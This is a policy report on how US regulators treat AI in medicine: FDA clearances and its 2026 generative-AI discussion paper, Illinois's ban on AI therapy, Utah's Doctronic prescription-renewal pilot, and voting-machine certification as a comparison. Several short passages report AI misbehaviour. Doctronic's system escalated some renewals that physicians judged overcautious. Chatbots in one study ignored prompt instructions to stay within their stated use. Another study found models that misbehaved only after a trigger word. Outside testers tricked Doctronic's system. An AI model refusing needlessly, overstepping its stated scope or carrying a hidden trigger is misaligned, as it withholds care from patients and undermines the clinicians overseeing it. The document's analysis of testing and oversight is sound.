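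UpDoc's language model has no role in the dosing decision, while Aidoc's model does the clinical work of examining the scan. Still, each clearance covers a stated use. If Aidoc adapted its model to find something new, the earlier clearance would not by itself cover that use, even if the change was easy to engineer. The American Hospital Association complains that the 510(k) process limits how many uses a maker can seek at one time, which may slow adoption and raise costs. That is a fair account of the drawbacks, but the process also requires someone to justify each use before the maker can sell the product for it.

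Aidoc's clearance is consistent with the department's statement about generative AI, because a foundation model can sort images into categories without generating anything. Aidoc is also developing a generative feature that interprets chest X-rays and drafts reports. That feature has only a "breakthrough designation", which gets a promising device more attention from the FDA but does not permit its sale.

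FDA's database does not reliably show how many cleared products contain foundation models. Innolitics reports that makers describe new architectures with the established term "deep learning" because this makes it easier to show equivalence to an older device, called the predicate. The 510(k) process gives makers a reason to stress how similar their product is to the predicate, but hospitals often want to know how it differs.

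### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority to do what it discusses. Formal policy may take years. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance only later. Change control plans began to appear in individual clearances around 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, so the next few clearances may matter more than the paper.

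The paper proposes to judge risk on a grid that combines how independently the software acts with how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. The least independent software gives information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease, without recommending anything. At the next level, software directs the user towards an action. More independent software acts under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent acts alone.

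Innolitics gives some of FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. FDA would expect more evidence from products higher on the grid, whether or not they contain a language model.

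FDA would look at what the software does in practice. An instruction would still be an instruction if the software added "talk to your doctor." A conversation can start with general information and gradually become more directive, so FDA would consider how realistic conversations develop. Products for patients might rank as riskier than products for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. Sending too many or too few people to the emergency department would count as a failure.

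Covington points out that the paper does not settle which generative functions are devices or explain how the grid relates to the three existing classes. A company could therefore place its product on the grid and still not know whether it has to file anything.

### Examining software like a doctor

A chatbot can receive an unlimited variety of questions, so nobody can test them all. Medical schools and licensing boards have the same problem with doctors, so they examine a sample of a doctor's knowledge, supervise early practice and re-evaluate later. FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment that borrows from this approach. According to Innolitics, the paper cites several earlier proposals, including a licensing framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2026.

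The first stage would be benchmarking, meaning large-scale testing away from patients. FDA suggests ten elements in four groups, and which ones apply to a product would depend on its use and risk.

| Group | Examples of what testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the product recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose under pressure from users, and admits uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Whether it knows current guidelines, asks the right follow-up questions, adjusts doses for weight and kidney function, and explains itself clearly |
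| Generalisability | Whether it answers consistently when someone rewords a question, and works equally well across accents, dialects and patient groups |
| Agentic skill | Whether it plans safely, notices when a tool fails, and stops for human approval before doing something irreversible |

The second stage, clinical confirmation, would test the product in conditions closer to real care. The company might run it on past patients' records or use "shadow deployment", in which the product works on live cases but nobody treating the patient sees its answers. The company might also have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or run a prospective study, though FDA would not require a prospective study of every product. Where a question has no single right answer, FDA suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician in practice.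 Another language model could do some of the grading if it was independent of both the device maker and the developer of the product's underlying model.

According to Innolitics, in both stages the company would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not the foundation model alone. The finished product is clearly the right thing to test, because a filter or a system prompt can change the answers a great deal. For the same reason, two hospitals that buy differently configured versions of a product may not be able to rely on the same test result.

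The comparison with doctors has limits. An exam predicts how a doctor will behave partly because the person who passes it is the same person who later treats patients, and nobody can replace most of that person's knowledge overnight. A public test may also have been in a model's training data, whereas a doctor can't have read every published exam question. FDA acknowledges this second problem, called contamination, in its paper. Tests can also miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions, as Betley and colleagues showed with models that misbehaved only after a particular word.

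In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, says that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. The paper does not explain how a maker should write the design requirements that would determine its pass marks. Lenz thinks this question should arguably come first. That seems right, since even a thorough test is of little use until someone has decided what counts as passing.

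FDA authorises products but US states license doctors, which also creates a legal difficulty. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that could perform a doctor's duties and expect confusion among regulators.

### Less testing before sale, more monitoring after

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours this trade-off, arguing that a study before sale measures one version of the model in one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics sells regulatory services to such companies, but its point that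 the study measures only one version is sound.

Lenz doubts that much will change. FDA has said before that evidence gathered after sale could fill gaps, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to act on that. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority, unlike most ideas about testing before sale.

Monitoring by sample works best for finding common mistakes. Suppose a dosing product makes a dangerous error in one conversation out of 10,000, and clinicians review 500 randomly chosen conversations each month. The chance that they sample at least one such error is about 5% in a month and about 45% over a year. If the product handles 100,000 conversations a month, around 120 patients will have encountered the error by the end of that year. Injury reports and automatic checks would improve the odds of detection, but testing before sale is hardest to give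 up for rare and serious errors.

### When somebody else owns the model

Many companies will build their products on a model from another developer, such as OpenAI or Google, and will know little about how that developer trained it. To address this, FDA has proposed a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The developer would give FDA confidential information about the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures in healthcare and safeguards, along with its commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could then refer to the file without seeing its contents. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to a capsule manufacturer that tells FDA what is in its gelatin but does not tell the drug company.

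Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that submitting the file would not authorise the model for any device use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information and asks what would make the scheme useful. If a start-up fine-tunes the model before building a product on it, the original developer's file no longer fully describes the model in the product.

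Updates are a more immediate problem. When a developer changes a model it serves over the internet, every product that relies on the model may behave differently, even though the device makers have done nothing. FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to such changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for handling changes in general, from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. The maker might also use a predetermined change control plan that requires each new version to pass the original benchmarks.

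Contracts can help by requiring the developer to give notice of changes or keep an old version available. Innolitics has also proposed repeating a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. Such checks seem worthwhile, given how many commercial endpoints failed Gao and colleagues' audit. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids the problem, because nobody else can alter its file. Open weights therefore make it easier for a careful device maker to keep its product the same, although they also make it harder to control who uses a model.

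FDA had received more than 500 comments when RAPS's *GenAI* reviewed them, and they gave conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis grid but asks FDA to refine it and leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. These groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Their argument is persuasive for a finished product from a large company, but less so when a hospital has altered the model.

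### Medical advice from products that are not devices

Everything described so far applies only to software that is a device. In 2024 Weissman and colleagues tested how well general chatbots avoid giving the kind of advice that a device gives. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 five clinical scenarios, five times each, and instructed them to keep within FDA's limits for software that is not a device. In emergencies, all 25 of one model's answers and 13 of the other's 25 (52%) still amounted to device-like advice.

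The sample was small and both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots. The legal point is less dated. Neither developer offered its model as a medical device, so giving the advice did not by itself make the model one. An instruction in the prompt also proved a weak way to keep a general-purpose model within a stated use, which is why FDA's proposed benchmarks include attempts to push a product beyond its purpose.

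Commercial chatbots still fall outside FDA's remit, according to MedTech Dive. One study it cites found that nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. The patient advocate Luis Gil Abinader wants more oversight of them whether or not they are marketed for health purposes. That would depart from device law by basing oversight on how people use a product instead of on its maker's stated purpose.

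Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with many companies choosing administrative tasks that do not trigger device rules. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that gives users personal wellness recommendations based on their data. Dexcom said the feature did not require a filing. UpDoc's patients also report their glucose readings and receive advice, but the advice is an insulin dose, and UpDoc needed clearance.

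The FDA is also testing a route between the two. Companies in its TEMPO pilot may collect data on real patients without first getting the authorisation normally required before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### Software that advises doctors

Congress has excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. The exclusion covers only software for health professionals, and does not cover software that analyses medical images. To qualify, the software must support the professional's judgement without replacing it, and must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation. According to Arnold & Porter, these two considerations are also central to FDA's January 2026 guidance. The discussion paper does not change that guidance.

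A tool that shows a pharmacist the relevant page of the formulary beside its suggested dose might well qualify, but the same tool offered to patients would not. Language models make the second condition hard to apply, because a model can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. A pharmacist with time to check the formulary can still catch a mistake, but a doctor in an emergency often can't, so the emergency results in the chatbot experiment are the most worrying.

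### Off-label use and the hospital that builds its own

FDA's control over a cleared device falls mainly on the company that sells it. Doctors may legally use a device for a purpose that FDA has not cleared, known as off-label use. Under US law, the device provisions do not limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device to a patient for any condition. For example, UpDoc's labelling says that patients with type 1 diabetes should not use it. The company cannot promote it for these patients, but device law would not stop a doctor from prescribing it to one of them. The doctor could still face a malpractice claim or action by the state medical board.

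This makes US device law weaker than the whitelist the health ministry had in mind. FDA clearance restricts what companies may sell and what they may claim, but leaves most decisions about use to the professional. A doctor who asks a general chatbot about a dose is not even using a device off-label, because the chatbot has no medical label.

It is less certain how the rules apply to a hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own wards. Software that the hospital builds to recommend doses has a medical purpose, so it looks like a device unless it qualifies as decision support. But FDA's rules are aimed mainly at those who market devices. Licensed practitioners who make or alter a device solely for use in their own practice are exempt from registering as manufacturers, and generally only those who must register have to file a 510(k). A single doctor who adapts a model for her own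 patients fits this exemption fairly well. It is less clear whether a chain of twenty hospitals does, and the exemption would not cover software sold to other hospitals.

Even where the law applies, FDA may never learn that the software exists. No company advertises it, and the hospital may think of it as an internal IT project. The hospital may also never check whether fine-tuning has weakened the model's safeguards. Owens says that large academic medical centres examine their AI tools carefully. A rural clinic with four staff has much less capacity to do so.

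States can regulate some of this conduct through their authority over the practice of medicine, which includes what a professional may delegate to software. Illinois has used that authority to ban AI therapy, while Utah has used it to permit one prescribing system.

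## Illinois's ban on AI therapy and Utah's permit for one prescribing system

In August 2025 Illinois made it illegal to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Five months later Utah announced that an AI system from one company, Doctronic, could renew certain prescriptions. The Illinois law regulates a use of AI, regardless of the model. Utah made an exception for a single product to its usual rule that only licensed people may authorise a prescription.

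### What Illinois forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Nobody may provide, advertise or offer such services to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them. The act also limits what the professionals may do. They may not let AI:

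- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate therapeutically with clients;
- generate recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

Only the third item makes an exception for human review. A therapist may therefore approve an AI-drafted treatment plan, but apparently may not use software that flags signs of despair in a transcript, even if she checks every flag. The second item is also broad, since therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to a distressed person in a professional setting. If a clinic's AI booking assistant replied kindly to a client who mentioned a panic attack, it might break the rule. The act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so on their face these four limits do not apply to psychiatrists.

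Professionals may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and general messages about logistics. They may also use it for "supplementary support", which includes keeping therapy notes, tracking progress in anonymised data and finding outside services for a client. If the software records or transcribes a session, the client must first receive written notice of the AI and its purpose, and agree to its use. Clicking through general terms of use does not count as agreement. The professional remains fully responsible for the software's output.

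These rules apply whichever model the therapist uses. She can take notes with a commercial chatbot or an open-weight model that a colleague has fine-tuned, and her duties stay the same after every update. But the act doesn't help her choose a good model for taking notes. And even if a therapy chatbot did well in a large clinical trial, offering it to the public without a therapist would still be illegal until the legislature changed the law.

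Illinois's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the act. It may investigate any alleged or suspected violation and, after a hearing, impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act does not provide for routine inspections or require anyone to report the tools they use, so the department will probably learn of most violations through complaints. The act also does not define what counts as one violation. A company with 50,000 users in Illinois could be fined up to $10,000 if its product counts as one violation, or up to $500 million if each user counts as a separate violation.

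### Chatbots that do not claim to be therapists

The act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people who have had similar problems, and publicly available self-help or educational material that does not claim to offer therapy. These exemptions make it hard to say whether the ban covers a general chatbot.

One argument that the act covers general-purpose chatbots is that it forbids providing therapy as well as advertising it, so a company cannot escape the ban just by avoiding the word. A chatbot that leads a depressed user through cognitive behavioural therapy exercises every evening for a month looks like a service to improve mental health. However, the phrase "provided to" suggests that the provider's purpose matters, and the developer of a general-purpose model did not build it specifically for therapy. The developer could also call the answers self-help material, which the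 act exempts, though the legislature may well have had books and websites in mind.

The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail for a chatbot that only answers what users ask. A company that gives its chatbot a soothing persona and markets it to anxious people has a much weaker case, whatever its disclaimer says. If the narrower reading is right, the act does not cover the general chatbots that many people use for help with their mental health. It could even push some people from apps designed for therapy to chatbots that are not. An Illinois therapist could not, for example, let Limbic's voice agent speak to her clients.

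In December 2024, Utah signed an agreement with the developer of ElizaChat, an app meant to improve teenage students' mental wellness. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company must pass severe cases to trusted adults and has 30 days to correct the app if a conversation strays into therapy that requires a licence. In Illinois, the first such conversation could break the law.

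### How Utah's sandbox works

ElizaChat's agreement came from Utah's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the state suspends particular rules for a company while it tests a product under supervision. The Utah legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run it. The office can waive a rule only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement covers "one named company, one described product, and one defined set of tasks". The first term lasts at most 12 months, and the office can end it at any time for any reason.

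According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a company provides a demonstration version before signing an agreement, so that officials can attack it to find weaknesses. If the product generates text, the company also provides a list of its own adversarial tests. This resembles product approval, although the office says an agreement is not an endorsement. Texas, Arizona and Delaware also have sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years.

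A state sandbox cannot waive federal law. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether a later Utah prescribing system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. The question has little practical effect on Doctronic for now, because the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

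### What Doctronic may do

The state released the contract that governs the pilot as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), although the parties had signed it in October 2025. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of a current prescription. The system compares the label with records from Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy data, then asks about side effects, new illnesses, allergies and other medicines. If a renewal seems appropriate, the system authorises a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply; otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

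The original list contained 192 drugs, including lisinopril for blood pressure, metformin for diabetes and sertraline for depression. It excluded controlled substances and, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because the memorandum notes that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and proposes requiring a blood test for patients who take chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list. The office later removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, leaving 190.

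The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal after the pharmacy receives it. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark.

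Even a perfect score in the first phase would provide little information about rare errors. If the system made a dangerous recommendation for one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing none among the first 250 patients. The office has since tightened the rule. Each group of medicines can now leave the first phase only with the office's approval and after 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled. This should help, particularly with groups such as blood thinners that few of the first 250 patients may have been taking.

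The agreement leaves patients free to sue over errors, but Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026, the office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. It now states in its published answers that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

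Each renewal also carries a licensed physician's name. The office describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched", but this is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, in which the state's licensing division promises not to pursue a physician for unprofessional conduct if she is only the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. An injured patient could still sue her, but her licence would be at less risk than that of a doctor who renewed the same prescription without the system.

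### The licensing board objects

Doctronic's system went live in mid-December 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after that. On 20 April 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The signatories argued that every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

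The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They also suggested that the board had bypassed the state's open meetings law by writing outside a public meeting. But they invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

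This reply defends the first phase fairly well. It is weaker on the later phases, which are the reason for the pilot, and it does not explain why the board heard so late. Two weeks later, in its May memorandum, the office conceded part of the board's medical argument. It accepted that pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected but not her recent test results or diagnoses, and that this missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

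The memorandum still argues against requiring full medical records. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days without the prescriber's approval. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot might help most. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline. For blood thinners such as apixaban, it proposed questions about bleeding before each refill and a doctor's visit after about 90 days.

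These changes are sensible, and the medical board can take some credit for them. The memorandum attributes the concerns about particular drugs to public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. The medical board now has a working group that sees proposals before the office approves them. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in a June letter to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

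### The first results

By May 2026 Utah had published a data sheet on the pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget both report that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The table scales these percentages to 1,000 requests.

| System's decision | Requests | Physicians' view |
|---|---|---|
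| Recommend renewal | 720 | The first reviewer agreed with about 655 (91%) and wanted more information for about 65 |
| Escalate to a physician | 280 | Reviewers judged about 193 escalations (69%) warranted and about 87 overcautious |

Some accounts give an agreement rate of 97% instead of 91%. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post that finds the results "very reasonable", uses the higher figure and explains that it counts cases in which at least one of two physicians agreed with the system. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and agreed with the system in about two-thirds of them. That review could only raise the rate. The fairer figure is 91%, because a second review of the 655 approvals might have turned up objections too.

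Utah's slides for the licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, report that clinicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. That is a reasonable standard if the clinicians judge independently and have the facts they need, but here they judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the system approved a blood thinner without asking about a recent fall, a physician reading its notes might make the same mistake.

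The agreement requires the reviewers to hold a Utah licence but not to be independent of Doctronic, and it refers to the company's "in-house licensed physicians". Doctronic also compiles the monthly reports. Because the company wants to reach the second phase, it has an interest in the reviewers agreeing with its system, though doctors can still be honest about their employer's product. The state has since begun an outside check of the reported data, probably the most useful improvement it could make to the evidence.

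Agreement between the software and physicians is also only an indirect measure of what happens to patients. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its reported disagreements no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A physician approved every renewal, so the absence of serious harm up to that point reflects the doctors' work at least as much as the software's.

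### When Doctronic changes its model

Utah's agreement does not name a model or version, and identifies the product only as a "multi-agent AI system" that carries out a described series of checks. It does not require Doctronic to notify the state or repeat the first phase when the company retrains or replaces a model. In its proposal, which is part of the contract, the company promises to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training.

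The state does have some ways to respond. Doctronic must follow the methods in its proposal, and only the office's director can approve an amendment, in writing. Switching to a completely different model is arguably an amendment, though Doctronic could reply that nothing in the proposal has changed if the new model asks the same questions and renews the same drugs. The monthly reports must include "technology assessments", which might mention a new model, and the office can demand further safeguards or end the agreement. The contract also requires software integrity checks, but these protect against tampering and would not stop the company from installing its own update.

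This is looser than UpDoc's federal clearance, which at least lists in advance the changes the company may make. The difference matters less in the first phase, because a physician sees each renewal before the pharmacy does. In the third phase, Doctronic could replace the model whose decisions physicians had agreed with and still keep the lighter review that their agreement had justified. A clause requiring full review of the first few hundred renewals after any change of model would solve most of this problem and add only a modest burden.

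Utah's newer pilots show another way to limit the damage from a worse model. In autumn 2026 the state allowed Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a physician approving each one for the first 100 patients. The company says its system can choose only from treatment pathways approved in advance, ASCO AI in Oncology reports. A worse model could still misread a photograph or choose the wrong cream. But if the software around the model enforces the limit, the model could not prescribe isotretinoin, a powerful oral acne drug that Nolla's agreement excludes.

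### What each state can see

Doctronic must report to Utah how many renewals its system accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed and what patients complained about, along with redacted excerpts from real cases. The law also requires the office to audit. But these reports cover only companies with an agreement, so if a Utah resident asks a general chatbot whether she can stop taking her blood-pressure pills, nobody reports the conversation to the state.

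Illinois receives no such data, so it will find it harder to tell whether its ban protects anyone. But its rule covers every company that offers therapy in the state, including ones the department has never heard of. The department may be able to prove a case with a complaint and a record of the conversations, without establishing which model produced them.

The difference matters for altered models, such as an open-weight model that somebody has fine-tuned to be warmer and to refuse less. If a start-up sells that model in Illinois as a therapist, it breaks the law just as it would with the original. The case is weaker against a hobbyist who only posts the weights online under the name "TherapistGPT", because somebody else must run the model. A fine would also be hard to collect from an anonymous uploader abroad. The act probably does not apply to a person who downloads the model and talks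 to it at home, because no one is providing a service to the public.

In Utah, a start-up that used the altered model to authorise renewals without an agreement would face the ordinary licensing laws. Doctronic could apparently use the same model in its approved system without telling anyone, provided that the system still followed the agreed steps. Yet Utah has one advantage unrelated to its sandbox. A person can get therapy directly from an altered model, but to get lisinopril she needs a pharmacist, who will look for a licensed prescriber's name on the order.

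## Voting machines: certification of an exact software build

Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not name a model or a version. The federal certificate for a US voting machine, by contrast, covers one exact build of the software, along with the hardware, the third-party programs that run beside it and the manuals. Voting machines mostly count marks on paper, which does not require AI, but election officials have used this kind of whitelist for about twenty years. That is long enough to see how well it works when software needs updating, security flaws appear or the people who run it come under political pressure.

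### From guidelines to certificate

Congress created the Election Assistance Commission in 2002, in response to problems in the 2000 elections. The commission writes the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, accredits the laboratories that test machines against them, and certifies the machines that pass. It cannot require anyone to buy a certified machine, but states can, and their laws vary. According to the commission's *Overview of Voting Systems Testing and Certification in the United States* (2025), 41 states require some part of the federal programme. About a dozen require federal certification, while others only require testing against federal standards or by an accredited laboratory. Florida runs its own programme.

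A new system goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer registers with the commission and submits its system to an accredited laboratory.
2. The laboratory reviews the source code, runs trial elections and checks the system against the guidelines. Version 2.0 of the guidelines has more than 1,000 requirements, on subjects from ballot secrecy to the temperatures that the hardware must withstand. Under the current programme manual, testers also try to break in.
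3. The commission's staff review the laboratory's report, and an official known as the Decision Authority decides whether to certify.
4. Before the certificate becomes final, engineers produce a "trusted build", a controlled translation of the reviewed source code into the program that the machines will run. The laboratory sends the commission the source code, the finished program, a description of the computer setup that produced it, and the hashes of its files.
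5. Each state tests the system against its own election law and decides whether to approve it.
6. County officials check that the equipment they receive matches the certified version, and run test ballots through it before an election.

The trusted build prevents a company from submitting one version of its source code for review and compiling its product from another. County officials can check the installed software years later by comparing its hashes with those in the commission's repository. Hashes suit voting machines better than AI models because every county is supposed to run an identical program, while suppliers often compress or reconfigure AI models.

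Local staff are responsible for most of the checking. The Election Assistance Commission's *Testing & Certification Program Manual, Version 2.0* (2015), since replaced by a third version, required state and local officials to confirm that a delivered machine was identical to the certified one. The commission reviews some machines in the field, collects fault reports and audits factories, but more than 10,000 jurisdictions run elections in the United States.

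### Minor changes and modifications

A manufacturer that wants to make a minor change to a certified system files an engineering change order, which an accredited laboratory must endorse and the commission must approve. Any larger change is a modification and needs new testing.

In November 2025 the commission approved a change order from Hart InterCivic, a Texan manufacturer, for its Verity Vanguard system. Hart's instructions told election officials which commands to type to compute a workstation's hashes, and Hart wanted to change the commands so that the output would be easier to compare with the values in the federal repository. The voting software did not change, but the laboratory still had to analyse the new commands and the commission still had to approve them. The commission gave its approval, without requiring further tests, in Piha-Paul's letter *Hart InterCivic, Inc. Hart ECO-01720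 Submitted for Approval* (2025).

The rule is this strict because federal law defines a voting system to include its documentation, and an official who follows bad instructions for checking hashes could accept an altered machine.

The choice between the two routes is less clear for small software changes. The 2015 manual allowed minor changes to software if they did not materially alter the system's reliability, functionality, capability or operation. The Election Assistance Commission's *Engineering Change Orders* (2025) page mentions only hardware, documentation and data, but the commission's overview from the same year gives security patches as an example of a minor change.

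Even a fairly contained modification can take months to test and document. Hart's Verity Voting 2.8 mainly added firmware for a ballot scanner called Vanguard Vault, and the other 14 Hart programs in the system kept their previous version number. According to *Certification Test Report* (Santos, 2026), the laboratory reviewed all the changed source code and tested the system for two weeks in November 2025. It then revised its report four times in response to the commission's comments and finished the final version on 22 April 2026, about five months after the testing.

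The report also lists the exact version of dozens of programs from other companies, including printer drivers and a 2019 release of Windows 10. This makes the certificate easy to check, but when Microsoft or a printer company fixes a fault in its product, the county cannot install the fix and still match the certified version.

### Old standards and certificates without an end date

The commission adopted version 2.0 of the guidelines on 10 February 2021. It certified the first system to that version, Verity Vanguard, on 7 July 2025, almost four and a half years later. Before polling places could use the system, states still had to test and certify it, and local governments had to find the money, buy the machines and train their staff (Hart InterCivic, 2025).

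Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, since a manufacturer cannot design a machine to meet a thousand requirements before it knows what they are. But during the wait, systems were certified to an older standard, as some have been since. The laboratory tested Verity Voting 2.8, for example, against the 2005 guidelines.

Certificates also have no expiry date. Until January 2026, the Election Assistance Commission had no procedure for withdrawing a certificate because a system was old. Its *End-of-Life Certification Review and Recission Policy* (2026) created one, but it applies only when the manufacturer no longer supports the system and no jurisdiction uses it in federal elections. An unsupported system therefore stays certified as long as one county uses it in those elections, and the policy gives nobody a reason to retire it.

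The certificate records that a particular build met a particular set of requirements when a laboratory tested it, which is quite different from what a security specialist would mean by "approved". If the requirements omit something important, the machine can pass and still be unsafe.

### The ImageCast X

Dominion Voting Systems, now called Liberty Vote, made the ImageCast X, a touchscreen device that prints a marked ballot for a separate scanner to count. Many states keep a few for voters who cannot mark a ballot by hand, but in Georgia almost everyone who votes in person uses one.

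In 2020 a federal court let a group of Georgia voters suing over the state's election technology have the machine examined. Their expert, University of Michigan computer scientist J. Alex Halderman, worked with Drew Springall of Auburn University. In about twelve person-weeks, they found serious weaknesses in nearly every part of the system that an attacker might reach, including some that could allow votes to be changed. Halderman has said he knows of no evidence that anyone has exploited these weaknesses in an election.

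| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2021 | Halderman files the report with the court, under seal |
| December 2021 | The court directs the parties to share it with Dominion |
| 3 June 2022 | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirms nine vulnerabilities and advises officials to reduce the risk as soon as possible |
| October 2022 | Dominion's corrected software enters federal testing |
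| 16 March 2023 | The Election Assistance Commission certifies the corrected software |
| June 2023 | The court releases a redacted version of the report |

Accredited laboratories had tested the ImageCast X repeatedly, and the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) and several states had certified it. The commission reviewed the findings in 2022 and published its conclusions in *EAC Issues Advisory on Dominion ImageCast X Component*. It agreed with CISA's recommended precautions and offered to speed up its review of any software patch. But it did not pursue decertification, because it found no breach of the guidelines under which it had certified the machine.

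The commission was probably right about its own rules. Those guidelines predated version 2.0, which it expected to require penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. If it was right, the case is more troubling for whitelists in general than a laboratory overlooking a breach of the rules, which a better laboratory could fix. The machine could meet every requirement that applied to it and still contain flaws that the government's own cybersecurity agency wanted officials to address quickly.

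The timetable is more encouraging, because federal testing and certification of the corrected software took about five of the fifteen months between the court's order to share the report with Dominion and the certificate. That is slow for a security fix, but Georgia's own decision caused a much longer delay.

### Georgia delays the update

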